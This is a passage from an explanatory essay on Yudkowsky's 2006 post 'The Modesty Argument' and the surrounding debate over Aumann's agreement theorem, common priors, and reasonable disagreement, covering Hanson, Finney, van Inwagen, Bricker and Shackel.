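# Yudkowsky's "The Modesty Argument" (2006) and Robin Hanson's replies

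## The theorem behind the argument and the debate before the blog, 1976 to 2006

Eliezer Yudkowsky posted "The Modesty Argument" on 10 December 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. In the essay he opposed the modesty argument, the claim that when two people know they disagree about a fact, each should move their probability estimate toward the other's until they agree.

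Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, and in 2001 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. He devoted part of his doctoral dissertation to persistent disagreement, and his papers supplied much of the case for the rule. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on the encryption software PGP, took Hanson's side and was good at thought experiments. The three had been arguing about the subject by e-mail since 2001, and their argument drew on a theorem from 1976.

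### Aumann's theorem

The theorem concerns idealised reasoners called Bayesians, who hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. A Bayesian's probabilities before taking in particular evidence are called the prior, and the revised probabilities are called the posterior. Two people have common priors if they would hold the same beliefs given the same information. Their beliefs can still differ when they have different information.

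A fact is common knowledge in the technical sense, which is stricter than the everyday one, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. The fact becomes common knowledge when one student announces it aloud.

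The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have common priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, no matter how different their evidence is. Aumann published the four-page paper "with some diffidence", since the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, colleagues at George Mason University, illustrated the proof with a story in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). John and Mary hear a noise, look out of neighbouring windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They trade opinions about its age until the opinions stop changing. John then estimates that the car is X years old, Mary estimates Y, and both estimates are common knowledge.

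Cowen and Hanson define the common set as every possible world in which John and Mary are mutually aware of exactly those two estimates. The real John knows much more than that he is in the common set, but he can ask what he would estimate if he knew only that. In some of these worlds he had an especially clear view, and in others he knows a lot about cars, but in all of them his reasons lead him to X. So if he knew only that he was in the common set, he would know that he had some good reason for X, without knowing which, and he would estimate X. By the same reasoning, Mary would estimate Y if she knew only that she was in the common set. But they would then have exactly the same information, and with common priors the same information gives the same estimate. Hence X = Y.

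Aumann's own version does this with sums. John's information divides the common set into pieces, and the event takes up the same share of the probability in every piece, so adding the pieces together gives that share for the whole set. Mary's information divides the same set differently, but the event's share is also constant across her pieces, so their sum gives her share for the whole set. The two shares are equal because both measure the event's probability within the same set, using the same prior.

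Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to guarantee agreement, as a small example of Aumann's shows. There are four equally likely states of the world, a, b, c and d, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that the true state is a or d. Ann can tell only whether the state is in the pair a, b or the pair c, d. Ben can tell only whether it is d. Suppose it is a. Ann has narrowed it down to a or b and answers 1/2, while Ben has narrowed it down to a, b or c and answers 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, yet the answers differ. They lack a further layer of knowledge, because Ben does not know that Ann knows his answer. He cannot rule out c, and in c Ann could not tell whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.

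If they tell each other their probabilities, they come to agree. When Ben announces 1/3, Ann learns that the state is not d. If the state were c, she would now know it and drop to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Ben learns that the state is not c either and moves to 1/2.

The same conversation illustrates a result that Hanson published in 2002. When two people take turns stating their opinions, those opinions should follow a random walk, meaning that neither person can publicly predict whether the other's next opinion will be higher or lower than the one just stated. When Ben says 1/3, he thinks there is a two-in-three chance that Ann will reply 1/2 and a one-in-three chance that she will reply 0. The average of those replies, weighted by their chances, is 1/3, the number he just stated. Ordinary arguments don't follow this pattern. If John says the car is six years old and Mary then says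 three, Mary can be fairly sure that John's next figure will be above three. Cowen and Hanson reason that if Mary is rational, John is not making efficient use of what her opinion tells him.

Aumann did not claim that people behave like the Bayesians in his theorem. He based the assumption of equal priors on the economist John Harsanyi's view that differences in probability estimates should come only from differences in information. Aumann admitted that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He thought the evidence inconclusive, though, because people who respect each other's acumen may still attribute to each other systematic biases of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. Much of the later debate is about whether a person is entitled to attribute such biases to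 others but not to themselves.

### "Are Disagreements Honest?"

Cowen and Hanson circulated the first version of their paper in April 2001 and the revised one in August 2004. They first show that Aumann's conclusion holds under weaker assumptions than his. John and Mary only need to be mutually aware that John's estimate is at least as high as Mary's, without knowing each other's exact estimates. They also do not need to be certain of what they are mutually aware of. If they are confident that both are honest and heard each other correctly, their estimates can differ only a little, and the more confident they are, the smaller the difference. A device called "impossible possible states" extends the result to people who do not know all logical truths. John and Mary can also be full of biases as long as each has a "rational core", like a company whose employees are irrational but whose chief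 executive treats their reports as data and corrects for their slant before issuing a statement.

Cowen and Hanson cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2004) that after exchanging only about a thousand bits, two Bayesians have less than a 10% chance of still disagreeing by more than 10%.

Common priors are the theorem's one essential assumption. Bayesians with different priors can disagree forever, even after sharing all their evidence. Whether ordinary disagreement is rational therefore depends on which differences in priors are rational, and theorists' answers range from "none" to "all". Cowen and Hanson leave that question open and ask an easier one, whether people who disagree live up to the standards they apply to others. They call disagreements dishonest if they come mainly from people violating standards that they profess and hold up for others. This is a milder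 sense of "dishonest" than usual, since most of these people sincerely believe what they say.

The prior Cowen and Hanson have in mind favours the person who holds it. Human DNA is far too small to encode an opinion on every topic people argue about, but it could encode the belief that one reasons better than others. Combined with accidents that shape first impressions, such as mood or how a question was framed, that single belief can sustain unlimited disputes. John thinks he reasons better than Mary, but he accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better. Cowen and Hanson object that John's chance of being right may depend on his experience, education or IQ, but not on the further fact that John is "me" to himself. They call this principle indexical independence.

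They cite the way people criticise others as evidence that people already accept some such principle. In one survey, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field, and observers find such expectations ridiculous. This is the shakiest step in the paper, because someone can laugh at the sociologists simply for holding expectations that cannot all come true, without rejecting every prior that favours its owner. Cowen and Hanson do say that their conclusion does not apply to anyone willing to embrace self-favouring priors and stop criticising other people for having them.

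To be an exception, a person would have to be what Hanson calls meta-rational, able to judge correctly how reliable his own reasoning is compared with other people's. In their paper, Cowen and Hanson define such a person more exactly as an honest truth-seeker who forms opinions as if he understood the theory of disagreement and who keeps to the standards most people uphold. Two such people, once they recognised each other, would stop having self-favouring disagreements. Cowen and Hanson estimate that if one person in ten thousand among two billion were meta-rational, and everybody had a hundred long conversations, there should be about a thousand such pairs. They know of none, apart from possible cases among cults and fans, where there is an obvious other explanation. So either meta-rational people are extremely rare or they cannot recognise each other, and in either case a reader has little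 reason to think he is one.

The paper ends with advice for a reader who wants to try anyway. Such a reader cannot agree with everyone, because other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle position. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for observable signs of self-deception and disagreeing only with people who show them more strongly than oneself. Psychologists had found that self-deceivers tend to have more self-esteem and less depression, and that skin-response measurements reveal less self-deception than speech does. Other commonly suggested signs include self-interest, emotional arousal, unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, ignorance of standard biases, and inability to state supporting arguments. Further research still needed to check all of these signs. Cowen and Hanson also recognize that each disputant might stress whichever signs count against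 the opponent, and they admit to having "no general recipe".

### Where priors come from

One can still defend ordinary disagreement by replying that reasonable people start from different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tried to rebut this by asking how people come to have their priors. If someone strongly believed that fleas sing, then learned that an experimenter had caused the belief by tampering with his brain, he would hardly think it rational to keep it. The same reasoning seems to apply to priors that come from accidents of birth.

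Standard models leave no room for the question, because in them everyone always knows everyone's prior. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier standpoint from which a person does not yet know which priors nature will hand out. The beliefs held from that standpoint are the pre-prior, written q. His condition, pre-rationality, is that a person's prior must fit that person's beliefs about how the prior came about:

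q_i(E | p_1, ..., p_N) = p_i(E)

The left side is the probability that person i's pre-prior gives to some event E, conditional on nature having assigned the priors p_1 to p_N to the N people involved. The right side is the probability that i's actual prior gives to E. Pre-rationality requires the two to be equal, as if i had acquired the prior by learning which priors everybody got and updating on that. Different people may have different pre-priors, since the condition relates each person's prior only to that person's own pre-prior.

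The formula is more restrictive than it seems. Hanson's example is two astronomers with the same data, one of whom favours an open, infinite universe and the other a closed, finite one. Suppose my prior gives the open universe a probability of 0.8 and yours gives it 0.3. The formula requires me to believe that the universe is open with probability 0.8 given that I got my prior and you got yours, and with probability 0.3 if our priors had been swapped. If I think the swap would have made no difference to the universe, these two probabilities have to be equal, which they aren't. To keep my prior, I have to believe that it tracks the size of the universe and that yours adds no information about that size. To keep yours, you have to believe that your prior tracks the size and mine adds nothing.

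Hanson argues that genetic differences do not justify different priors. Suppose a woman inherited a gene for optimism and her sister did not. By Mendel's rules the inheritance was random, so she did not get the gene because optimism was warranted. If she accepts those rules and still lets the gene set her expectations, she violates pre-rationality. Hanson adds that a tendency shared by the whole species may be consistent with pre-rationality, but that would not justify differences within the species. People who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same priors.

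Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, examines a weak point in the argument in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. Demski shares Hanson's intuition but doubts the formalism. No actual agent has a pre-prior. A theorist adds it to the agent's real beliefs, so it is unclear why a condition stated in terms of it should bind the agent. Demski discusses an example by Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two times in three or one time in three. The robot can know this history and keep its odd belief without breaking any law of probability. Demski thinks something is wrong with the robot, but pre-rationality provides no method for repairing it, as Dai had complained.

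In the comments on Demski's post, Hanson replied that he was collecting constraints on rationality one at a time, and that it was too much to ask for an algorithm for becoming fully rational from any starting point. Demski agreed that nobody should demand one up front, but held that a lasting failure to find one would count against the condition. That seems fair, and it means Hanson's paper shows less than its title suggests. Coherent people need not have common priors, though they will if they also accept a new norm that is attractive but unproved.

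### The argument by e-mail

Most of these points had come up on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, within a few weeks of the first version of Cowen and Hanson's paper, "How *You* Do Not Tell the Truth". On 2 May Yudkowsky (2001), in *How You Say You Tell the Truth*, replied that the evidence was consistent with a world in which rational people exist but seldom meet. He acknowledged that every reader would think themselves one of these rare people, so thinking it was no evidence of being one. A more careful reader would add a private reason, but outsiders would hear only another case of "I am not silly because of Cause X, which is unique to me". If geniuses are one in a million and people who overrate themselves one in ten, someone who claims to be a genius is 100,000 times more likely to be overrating themselves than to be a genius. Yudkowsky added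 that he judged himself substantially less self-deceptive than Hanson, but that nothing he could say would establish this and observers would have to look at his work.

Hanson answered the same evening. He agreed that rational people might be rare, but not that the situation was hopeless. He proposed that the two of them first study third parties to find signs of who is more or less self-deceived, and then apply those signs to themselves. A sufficiently cunning self-deceiver might choose signs that would later clear him, so Hanson preferred to rely on other people's research. His proposal repeats the advice from the end of the paper, with the added safeguard that they settle on the signs before judging themselves.

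Finney had trouble with common priors. He asked whether two humans sharing them or not was a matter of fact or a choice of method. Hanson replied on 4 May that Finney found this part hard "probably because that's the weakest part of our argument". He said he hoped to show that believing oneself more able than others, without evidence, is irrational in itself. The first version of "Uncommon Priors" dates from the following month.

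The random walk also puzzled Finney, because it seemed obvious to him that two reasonable people would approach a compromise step by step. Hanson said that no formal model of Bayesians exchanging information works that way. After reading further, Finney agreed. He had found contrived cases in which two people keep repeating their differing opinions and then suddenly agree, because each learns something from the other's repetition (as Ben does from Ann's second "1/2"). He thought such procedures useless for human beings and suggested using track records instead. Each person would note how confident he felt and how often he had been right when he felt that confident, and both would adopt the belief with the better record. Hanson suggested treating a predictable disagreement as a newly discovered bias and shifting one's belief the other way.

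Yudkowsky accepted much of the case at this stage. On 6 May he told another list member that to persist in disagreeing with someone is to believe that the other person is less rational, a belief that is "of course, often correct". The problem, he said, was that everybody acted as if it were correct in their own case. The next day Curt Adams argued that opinions are weak evidence, since it is easy to find uninformed people who firmly disbelieve something true, so Bayesians should update very little on hearing one. Yudkowsky replied that this ignored the possible symmetry between the two observers. In his view, a perfect Bayesian has no reason to defer to humans, except to one who might plausibly know something new, but a human who disagrees with another human has to consider that the mistake may be their own. When all humans rate their own rationality well above average, he argued, the likely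 explanation is an evolved bias. His 2006 objections returned to the difference between a perfect Bayesian's position and a human's.

In an exchange on 8 May, Yudkowsky pointed out that a person can prefer his own judgment because he is better informed, and that this need not produce disagreement. Both people may recognise that Pat knows more and settle on an opinion close to Pat's. Hanson clarified that he meant the time after each had considered the other's opinion and updated on it. He objected to any difference that remained once both had allowed for who knew more, not to giving their opinions unequal weight.

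In March 2005, Russell Wallace, another member of the successor list, said that he would not have reached Yudkowsky's estimates even with Yudkowsky's experiences, because genes and personality also shape belief. Finney (2005) answered with a thought experiment meant to remove those differences. A machine duplicates you. You and your copy study the same question separately for a year, then announce your estimates at the same moment. You say 1/10 and your copy says 9/10. You could as easily have been the copy, and with his information you would presumably have reached his estimate, so it is hard to see why you should favour 1/10 just because it is yours. Finney then added the restriction that the copies may exchange only their updated estimates, never their reasons. He argued that they must still converge if each regards the other as an honest, rational truth-seeker.

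The duplicates have common priors by construction, and common priors are the one assumption Cowen and Hanson could not relax. Wallace could have accepted everything Finney said about the duplicates and still disagreed with Yudkowsky, who was not a duplicate of him and need not have shared his priors.

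## The dispute over van Inwagen and David Lewis, November and December 2006

In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, posted on 28 November 2006, Hanson accused the philosophers Peter van Inwagen and Phillip Bricker of bias for continuing to disagree with David Lewis. Hanson guessed that Lewis, who had died in 2001, was the most important philosopher of the previous half century. According to Hanson, van Inwagen and Bricker had run out of arguments against Lewis but still thought they were justified in disagreeing with him.

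### Van Inwagen's private insight

Hanson dated van Inwagen's paper to 1992, which is probably too early. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen discusses a newspaper review from July 1993, and he read versions of the paper at a colloquium that year. It appeared in print in 1996 as *It Is Wrong, Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone, to Believe Anything*.

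The title comes from the Victorian writer W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen complained that critics of religion apply this rule only to religious beliefs, although few philosophical or political beliefs would satisfy it. He gave three of his own beliefs as examples: that free will is incompatible with determinism, that unrealised possibilities are not physical objects, and that human beings are not four-dimensional things extended in time. Lewis rejected all three, though he perfectly understood every argument van Inwagen could give for them.

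Van Inwagen's "best guess" was that he had some insight into these questions that Lewis lacked. The insight had to be incommunicable, since he had done all he could to convey it to Lewis. He allowed that the guess might be wrong and was confident only that something could justify a person in such a position, partly because he did not want to end up with no philosophical opinions at all. He also used the guess to pose a dilemma for critics of religion. If evidence means what people can produce in a courtroom or a laboratory, it does not support most philosophical beliefs, or philosophers would agree more than they do. If it includes private insight, nobody can be sure that religious believers have none.

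Hanson took van Inwagen to be claiming a right to disagree with "someone much smarter". But van Inwagen had called Lewis formidable rather than superior, and had described the general problem as disagreement with people "at least equally well qualified". One commenter suggested that "Beware disagreeing with van Inwagen" would have been an equally good title. A person who knows he is the weaker thinker has a reason to defer, but if the two men were equals, Lewis would have to change his view as much as van Inwagen would.

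Van Inwagen later came to doubt the guess, in a chapter for Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010). He still thought that private evidence exists. For instance, he could sometimes tell that his wife was angry when nobody else could, and he could not say how he knew. Perhaps some quirk of his brain likewise let him see a logical connection that Lewis missed. But he disagreed with able philosophers on many questions, and he found it hard to believe that he had a lucky quirk for each of them. He ended the chapter unable to give up his opinions or answer the sceptic.

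### Bricker's epistemic chauvinism

Bricker and Lewis disagreed about what it means to be actual. Lewis held that every way a world could be is a real, concrete world, and that "actual" works like "here", so each world is actual for the people in it. Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, accepted the many worlds but insisted that actual things differ in kind from merely possible ones.

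Lewis argued against that combination. He said that some merely possible people must have experiences that exactly match ours. We then cannot use our evidence to rule out that we are among them, so we don't know that we are actual. Lewis thought we obviously do know this, and he concluded that actuality cannot be a special property that some worlds have and others lack.

Bricker answered that "actual" applies by its meaning to the speaker and to whatever is of the speaker's basic kind, so anyone who understands the word can know that they are actual. But on the version of the theory he prefers, a merely possible person who thinks "I am actual" is deceived, despite having the same evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning as Bricker. That person lacks only the right perspective. Bricker calls people who accept that knowledge can work this way "epistemic chauvinists", and happily counts himself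 as one. His position plainly contradicts Cowen and Hanson's principle that being "me" has no bearing on one's chance of being right.

Hanson quoted the definition and then Bricker's line, "The light of reason, I simply conclude, shines on me and not on them." In the paper, "them" refers to philosophers who deny that merely possible things exist. Lewis agreed with Bricker that they do exist.

Hanson e-mailed Bricker to say that the blog had featured him. "Caricatured, is more like it," Bricker replied in the comments. He had written over 16,000 words on arguments and counterarguments. He said that every philosopher ultimately relies on assumptions that nobody can prove and that equally able people reject. One can respond by believing nothing, or by believing while denying that one is justified, which he found psychologically impossible. He preferred to believe and to think himself justified.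 He added that Lewis had done the same, accepting the law of non-contradiction while knowing that no argument would sway someone who rejected it. Bricker thought that refusing to examine the other side's arguments would be objectionable bias, but that examining them and remaining unconvinced would not.

Bricker also denied having granted that Lewis was smarter or had the better arguments. He said that only a tiny minority of philosophers accept Lewis's views on possible worlds, while many believe that merely possible things, if there are any, differ in status from actual ones. Hanson accepted this as "meeting my challenge", reasoning that one very smart person is more likely to have erred than the vast majority of philosophers. Bricker then pointed out that the majority agreed with him only on that principle, not about possible worlds. On reflection, Hanson found Bricker's position less tenable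 than van Inwagen's, because van Inwagen at least claimed some extra evidence, while Bricker admitted that his deceived counterparts had all the evidence he had.

Counting how many people hold each view, as Hanson recommended, favours Bricker over Lewis on the status of actual things, but it counts against both on whether merely possible things exist at all.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky also thought van Inwagen had made a mistake, but a different one. "If you have an incommunicable insight, it means something is wrong," he wrote in the same thread. In his view, someone with such an insight does not understand how his own mind is producing the conclusion, and adopting Lewis's conclusion instead will not help him understand it any better.

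Yudkowsky's example was Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers you two boxes. Box A holds a thousand dollars, and box B holds a million only if the being predicted that you would take B alone. Some philosophers would take only B, and others think it irrational to leave A behind. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to start arguing over how many boxes to take. He said that the trouble lies in human intuitions, and that the problem is solved only when one can see how those intuitions create it and the confusion goes away.

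By that standard Lewis was not finished either, unless he could explain where van Inwagen's intuition came from. Yudkowsky also asked whether Lewis might have started from an incommunicable insight of his own and found the clever arguments afterwards. Hanson said he didn't know Lewis's intellectual history, and asked what grounds a person could have for trusting his own hidden reasoning over someone else's when his visible reasoning was worse.

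Yudkowsky compared adopting Lewis's view out of trust in him to his own earlier belief that light was made of waves. He had believed this because physicists said so, without knowing what they meant by "wave", and he doubted that the belief could even count as true. Hanson agreed that van Inwagen would still have much work to do if he deferred to Lewis, but said that choosing which ideas to explore is separate from forming one's best current estimate. That seems right, since Yudkowsky gave van Inwagen good advice about what to work on but didn't address how confident he should be in the meantime.

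Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Bricker's "light of reason". He argued that thinking is a physical process, so when two people disagree, some difference between their brains must explain it, and he asked by what criterion Bricker called his side of the difference "reason". If Bricker had judged his basic assumptions by a higher standard, they were open to argument and not really basic, and if he had not, he had no right to call them "reason". Bricker answered that "light of reason" was a term of art, and that mathematicians are in the same position with the axioms of arithmetic. The comparison is limited, because hardly anyone who understands those axioms rejects them, while most philosophers reject Bricker's worlds.

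### Shackel's defence and Hanson's analysis of hunches

On 6 December the philosopher Nicholas Shackel posted *Reasonable Disagreement*, in which he built an argument on van Inwagen's behalf:

1. Philosophers have reached no consensus on many important questions.
2. The beliefs they can communicate to each other do not adequately explain why.
3. So they must also have incommunicable beliefs, which are insights when they are true.
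4. There is no reason to think that philosophers are irrational.
5. Van Inwagen's position and Lewis's are each justified by the evidence each man has.
6. Both men have examined everything they know to be relevant.
7. The evidence of each includes either incommunicable insights or errors that he cannot tell apart from insights.
8. Nothing they have been able to tell each other has exposed such an error.
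9. Therefore they can reasonably disagree.

Shackel comes close to assuming his conclusion when he says that both positions are justified. He also concedes that neither van Inwagen nor Lewis can tell an insight from an error that feels like one, so it is hard to see why either should favor his own view.

Hanson pressed this point in the comments after defining some terms. An impression is any influence on belief that is hard to communicate. A hunch is an impression that seems to the person to have a sound basis they are not fully conscious of. A hunch that moves belief in the right direction is an insight, and any other hunch is misleading. A powerful hunch is one whose basis seems unusually strong for a hunch.

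Van Inwagen has a hunch and reasonably presumes that it is an insight. When he learns that Lewis disagrees, he has to conclude that Lewis has a contrary hunch. If van Inwagen's hunch is powerful, Lewis is unlikely to have an equally powerful one, because such hunches are rare. But then van Inwagen can tell Lewis how powerful it is, and Lewis should change his mind. If the hunch is ordinary, van Inwagen has no basis for thinking it more likely than Lewis's to be an insight. Hanson concluded that, in every case, both men should choose a middle belief that reflects the relative quality of their hunches.

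This is Hanson's clearest account of what two people in a dispute should do. It greatly weakens the appeal to an "incommunicable" insight, because van Inwagen can still tell Lewis how strong the insight seems to him. Hanson gave no formula for the middle belief. With a simple weighted average, for example, if van Inwagen gives his thesis 90%, Lewis gives it 10%, and they agree that Lewis's hunch is twice as good, both should end up at about 37%.

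The scheme depends on people reporting the strength of their hunches honestly and accurately. Hanson had already told Bricker that they usually don't, because most insistence comes from overconfidence. If people insisted only when they had especially strong evidence, others would reasonably give way. As it is, two people who both announce powerful hunches are little closer to settling their disagreement.

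A commenter named Guy rejected this description. He said that van Inwagen had a belief about free will, not a mere hunch, and that many epistemologists would let him use that belief as a premise, even in an argument that Lewis was mistaken. Hanson replied that moral philosophers call it a self-favouring bias when people give their own actions extra benefit of the doubt, and asked why beliefs should be different. Guy's rule would also entitle Lewis to conclude, in the same way, that van Inwagen was mistaken.

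### Disagreement about a priori questions

Shackel's further argument applied only to a priori questions, which people settle by thought rather than observation. He granted that disagreement can be evidence when the facts cause people's beliefs, as when two witnesses see the same car, but he thought philosophical doctrines were different.

Shackel took the question of how people persist through time as his example. Lewis thought that a person has a different part at each moment, much as a road has a different part in each town. One of his reasons was that the same person is bent when sitting and straight when standing, and nothing can have both shapes, so the shapes must belong to different parts. Shackel said that van Inwagen could respond to this only by examining Lewis's reasons, including his doctrine about what kind of property a shape is. He said that if either man added "the other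 disagrees with me" to his premises, it would be an "idle cog".

Hanson answered with "impossible possible worlds", the device from his paper with Cowen. For example, 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible world, so an ideal reasoner is certain of it and has nothing to learn from anyone else's answer. A person multiplying in his head is not certain. To represent his doubt, one adds worlds in which the product is 418 or some other wrong number, and gives them some probability. These worlds contain contradictions he has not yet found. As he does more analysis, he makes fewer such mistakes.

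Now suppose that you get 408 and a friend gets 418, that each of you is right nine times in ten on such sums, and that your errors are independent and scattered over many numbers. Your probability for 408 falls from 90% to about 47%. 418 gets the same probability, and the remaining 5% or so is the chance that you are both wrong. If the friend is right 99 times in 100, the odds are eleven to one in favour of 418, even though 408 is correct. The disagreement alone changes your probabilities, without your hearing any of the friend's reasons, even though arithmetic is as a priori as any subject.

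Hanson had also studied people who want to be Bayesians but lack the computing power. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) argues that if two such people have a common prior and their estimates pass some easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a question only if they also agree to disagree about an average error. That average is the same whatever the world is like, so their dispute is not ultimately due to one of them having better information about the world.

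The philosopher Hilary Kornblith made a similar case against the idle cog in Feldman and Warfield's collection, using an example from David Christensen. Two friends who are good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill and arrive at different shares. Both should suspend judgment and recalculate, even though neither has given a reason. Kornblith noted that the friends will soon find the error, whereas philosophers who have studied a question for years cannot settle it by going through the arguments again. He concluded that philosophical beliefs are typically unjustified when equally qualified people reject them. Hanson's answer to Shackel leaves out this contrast between arithmetic and philosophy. The calculation about 17 × 24 needed a figure for how often each person is right, and nobody has such a figure for metaphysicians, so although disagreement counts for something in metaphysics,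 it is hard to say how much.

Shackel was willing to give up the Bayesian standard instead. He argued that people do reasonably disagree, so if the standard implies that they cannot, it is false. Yudkowsky, who would soon post his own case against the modesty argument, sided with Hanson. He said that everybody can observe that philosophers disagree, but not that their disagreement is reasonable. The feeling that it is reasonable is weak support, he added, because well-known errors feel reasonable too, such as judging a detailed story more probable than one part of it. Shackel replied that Yudkowsky was assuming Bayesianism, and that it was no less reasonable to start from the premise that people reasonably disagree. Shackel could have defended that premise by rejecting common priors while keeping Bayes' rule.

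### "Agreeing to Agree"

A reader of Shackel's post had asked for a layman's account of Aumann's agreement theorem. On 10 December, the same day as Yudkowsky's essay, Finney posted *Agreeing to Agree*. He wrote that two honest, rational people who respect each other must agree about any question of fact once each has heard what the other thinks. His summary leaves out the theorem's requirement of common knowledge.

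Finney distinguished two ways to take the result. As a description of human behaviour it is obviously wrong, because people disagree persistently and treat "agreeing to disagree" as a sign of respect. Finney wondered whether this was only politeness, and whether people sense at some level that failing to agree shows a lack of good faith.

The result can also serve as a norm for rational thinkers. Finney was struck by how hard many people resist it when they first hear of it. They look for loopholes, and he acknowledged that some exist, most notably the assumption of common priors, though he thought later extensions of the theorem had made these harder to rely on. He found the resistance odd because people freely admit to other biases. They concede that humans overrate themselves, and overconfidence is probably a large part of why disagreements last. Yet they are much more reluctant to admit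 that their conclusions are probably no better than average than to admit the same about their abilities. Finney's explanation was that seeing the connection takes a rather complex chain of reasoning, though he noticed that people resist even after following it.

A commenter named Monty offered a counterexample. Two people look at a printed digit, and one sees a 0 and the other a 1. If each defers to the other, they still disagree. The answer in the thread was that switching is informative, because someone who switches reveals that he did not get a very good look. The other may then switch back, and after some rounds they should settle on the answer of whoever saw better. If neither will switch, one of them has probably had some bizarre lapse of vision, and neither has any particular reason to assume it was the other.

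Finney said that knowing the theorem had made him less committed to his positions in everyday arguments. He sometimes remained unpersuaded, but he now recognised that he could do so only by seeing the other person as irrational and biased. Monty objected that the other person "could just be mistaken". But that possibility does not justify keeping one's own view, which could also be mistaken.

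## Yudkowsky's post of 10 December 2006

Yudkowsky opened the post by stating the modesty argument: people who have common knowledge that they disagree about a question of simple fact should move their estimates toward each other's, for example by all adopting the average. He added the common knowledge condition after Finney described a case in which two people, each told about a different coin, rightly move away from each other's first estimates.

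In the comments, Yudkowsky described the procedure in everyday terms. You sit down with someone who disagrees with you, and you each give your reasons. If you still disagree, you treat your failure to persuade them as further evidence and shift toward their view. They do the same, and you both keep going until you agree. He said he would follow this procedure with someone he saw as his equal, but he objected to making it universal, which he thought Hanson was doing.

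### Five maps of a city

Yudkowsky first explained how he could accept Aumann's theorem but reject the rule it had inspired. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so could five maps he made up in his living room with the curtains drawn, even if they matched nothing outside. So accuracy implies consistency, but not the reverse. Aumann's Bayesians each try only to be accurate, and their agreement is a by-product, which is why the theorem is surprising. People who set out to agree are copying the by-product, and the theorem doesn't show that this will make them more accurate. In a comment, Yudkowsky described this as imitating the "surface features" of Bayesians without the mechanism that produces them.

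The maps show a real gap in the step from the theorem to the rule, but they don't make disagreement harmless. If one map puts the railway station north of the river and another puts it south, at least one is wrong. If both mapmakers walked around the city, each map is also evidence about where the station is. Cowen and Hanson recommend listening to others for this kind of reason. John should consider Mary's opinion because she may know something he doesn't, and because she reached it in a different mental context, with her own assumptions and recent thoughts. Since he doesn't know which context is more reliable, he should average over as many as he can. John moves toward Mary because he wants to be accurate, and the living-room maps don't count against that reason.

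### The creationist's contract

Yudkowsky conceded a mathematical point in favour of modesty. One way to measure accuracy is the log score, the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what turned out true. It is zero for someone who was certain of the truth, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Because the logarithm's curve bends downward, the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. So if people who disagree all adopt the mean of their probabilities, their average score improves, whoever was right.

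Yudkowsky gave no figures, so the numbers in this example are not his. Suppose one person gives a true claim a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. With natural logarithms, they score -0.01 and -4.61, an average of about -2.31. If both move to 0.5, each scores -0.69. The average is much better, but only because the person who was wrong gains so much, while the person who was right drops from -0.01 to -0.69.

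Yudkowsky imagined a creationist proposing a contract under which they would both assign 50% probability to natural selection, using drugs or hypnosis to make the change last. He agreed that this would improve their combined score, and that he should accept if he valued the creationist's accuracy as much as his own, but he would be accepting out of altruism. The contract would not make creationism more likely, and if he already thought it 50% probable, he would not need a contract. He regarded rationality as an individual matter because it concerns only whether something is actually true.

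A later commenter compared the contract to a prisoner's dilemma, because even two perfect altruists would each think it best for only the other to move. In the example, if only the person who is wrong moves, the average score is -0.35, which is better than the -0.69 they get if both move.

So a gain for the group is not automatically a gain for each member. Cowen and Hanson could accept this, since they say in a footnote that they consider truth-seeking only at the individual level. But the individual doesn't know that he is the one who is right. Let q be the chance that he is (it has nothing to do with the pre-priors in Hanson's formula). His expected score if he stays at 0.99 is

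q ln 0.99 + (1 - q) ln 0.01

and if he moves to 0.5 it is -0.69 whatever happens. The two are equal when q is about 0.85.

| Chance of being right (q) | Expected score at 0.99 | Expected score at 0.5 | Expected score at q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | -2.31 | -0.69 | -0.69 |
| 0.70 | -1.39 | -0.69 | -0.61 |
| 0.85 | -0.70 | -0.69 | -0.42 |
| 0.95 | -0.24 | -0.69 | -0.20 |

Moving to the middle therefore beats staying put only if q is below about 0.85, or below about 0.75 if accuracy is measured by squared error, which Yudkowsky also mentioned. Reporting q itself is always best under either measure. The dispute is then about what entitles a person to a high q.

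### The veil of ignorance and the waking mind

Yudkowsky thought the central argument for modesty resembled the "veil of ignorance" of the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they would occupy. In a dispute, you don't know whether you are the honest truth-seeker or the stubborn self-deceiver. A creationist is as sure as you are that the other person is the fool. Behind this veil, q is 0.5, and your expected score from staying at 0.99 is -2.31, which equals the pair's average score. If the veil is legitimate, whatever improves the group's score also improves your own expected score, so Yudkowsky can no longer rely on the distinction he had just drawn between them.

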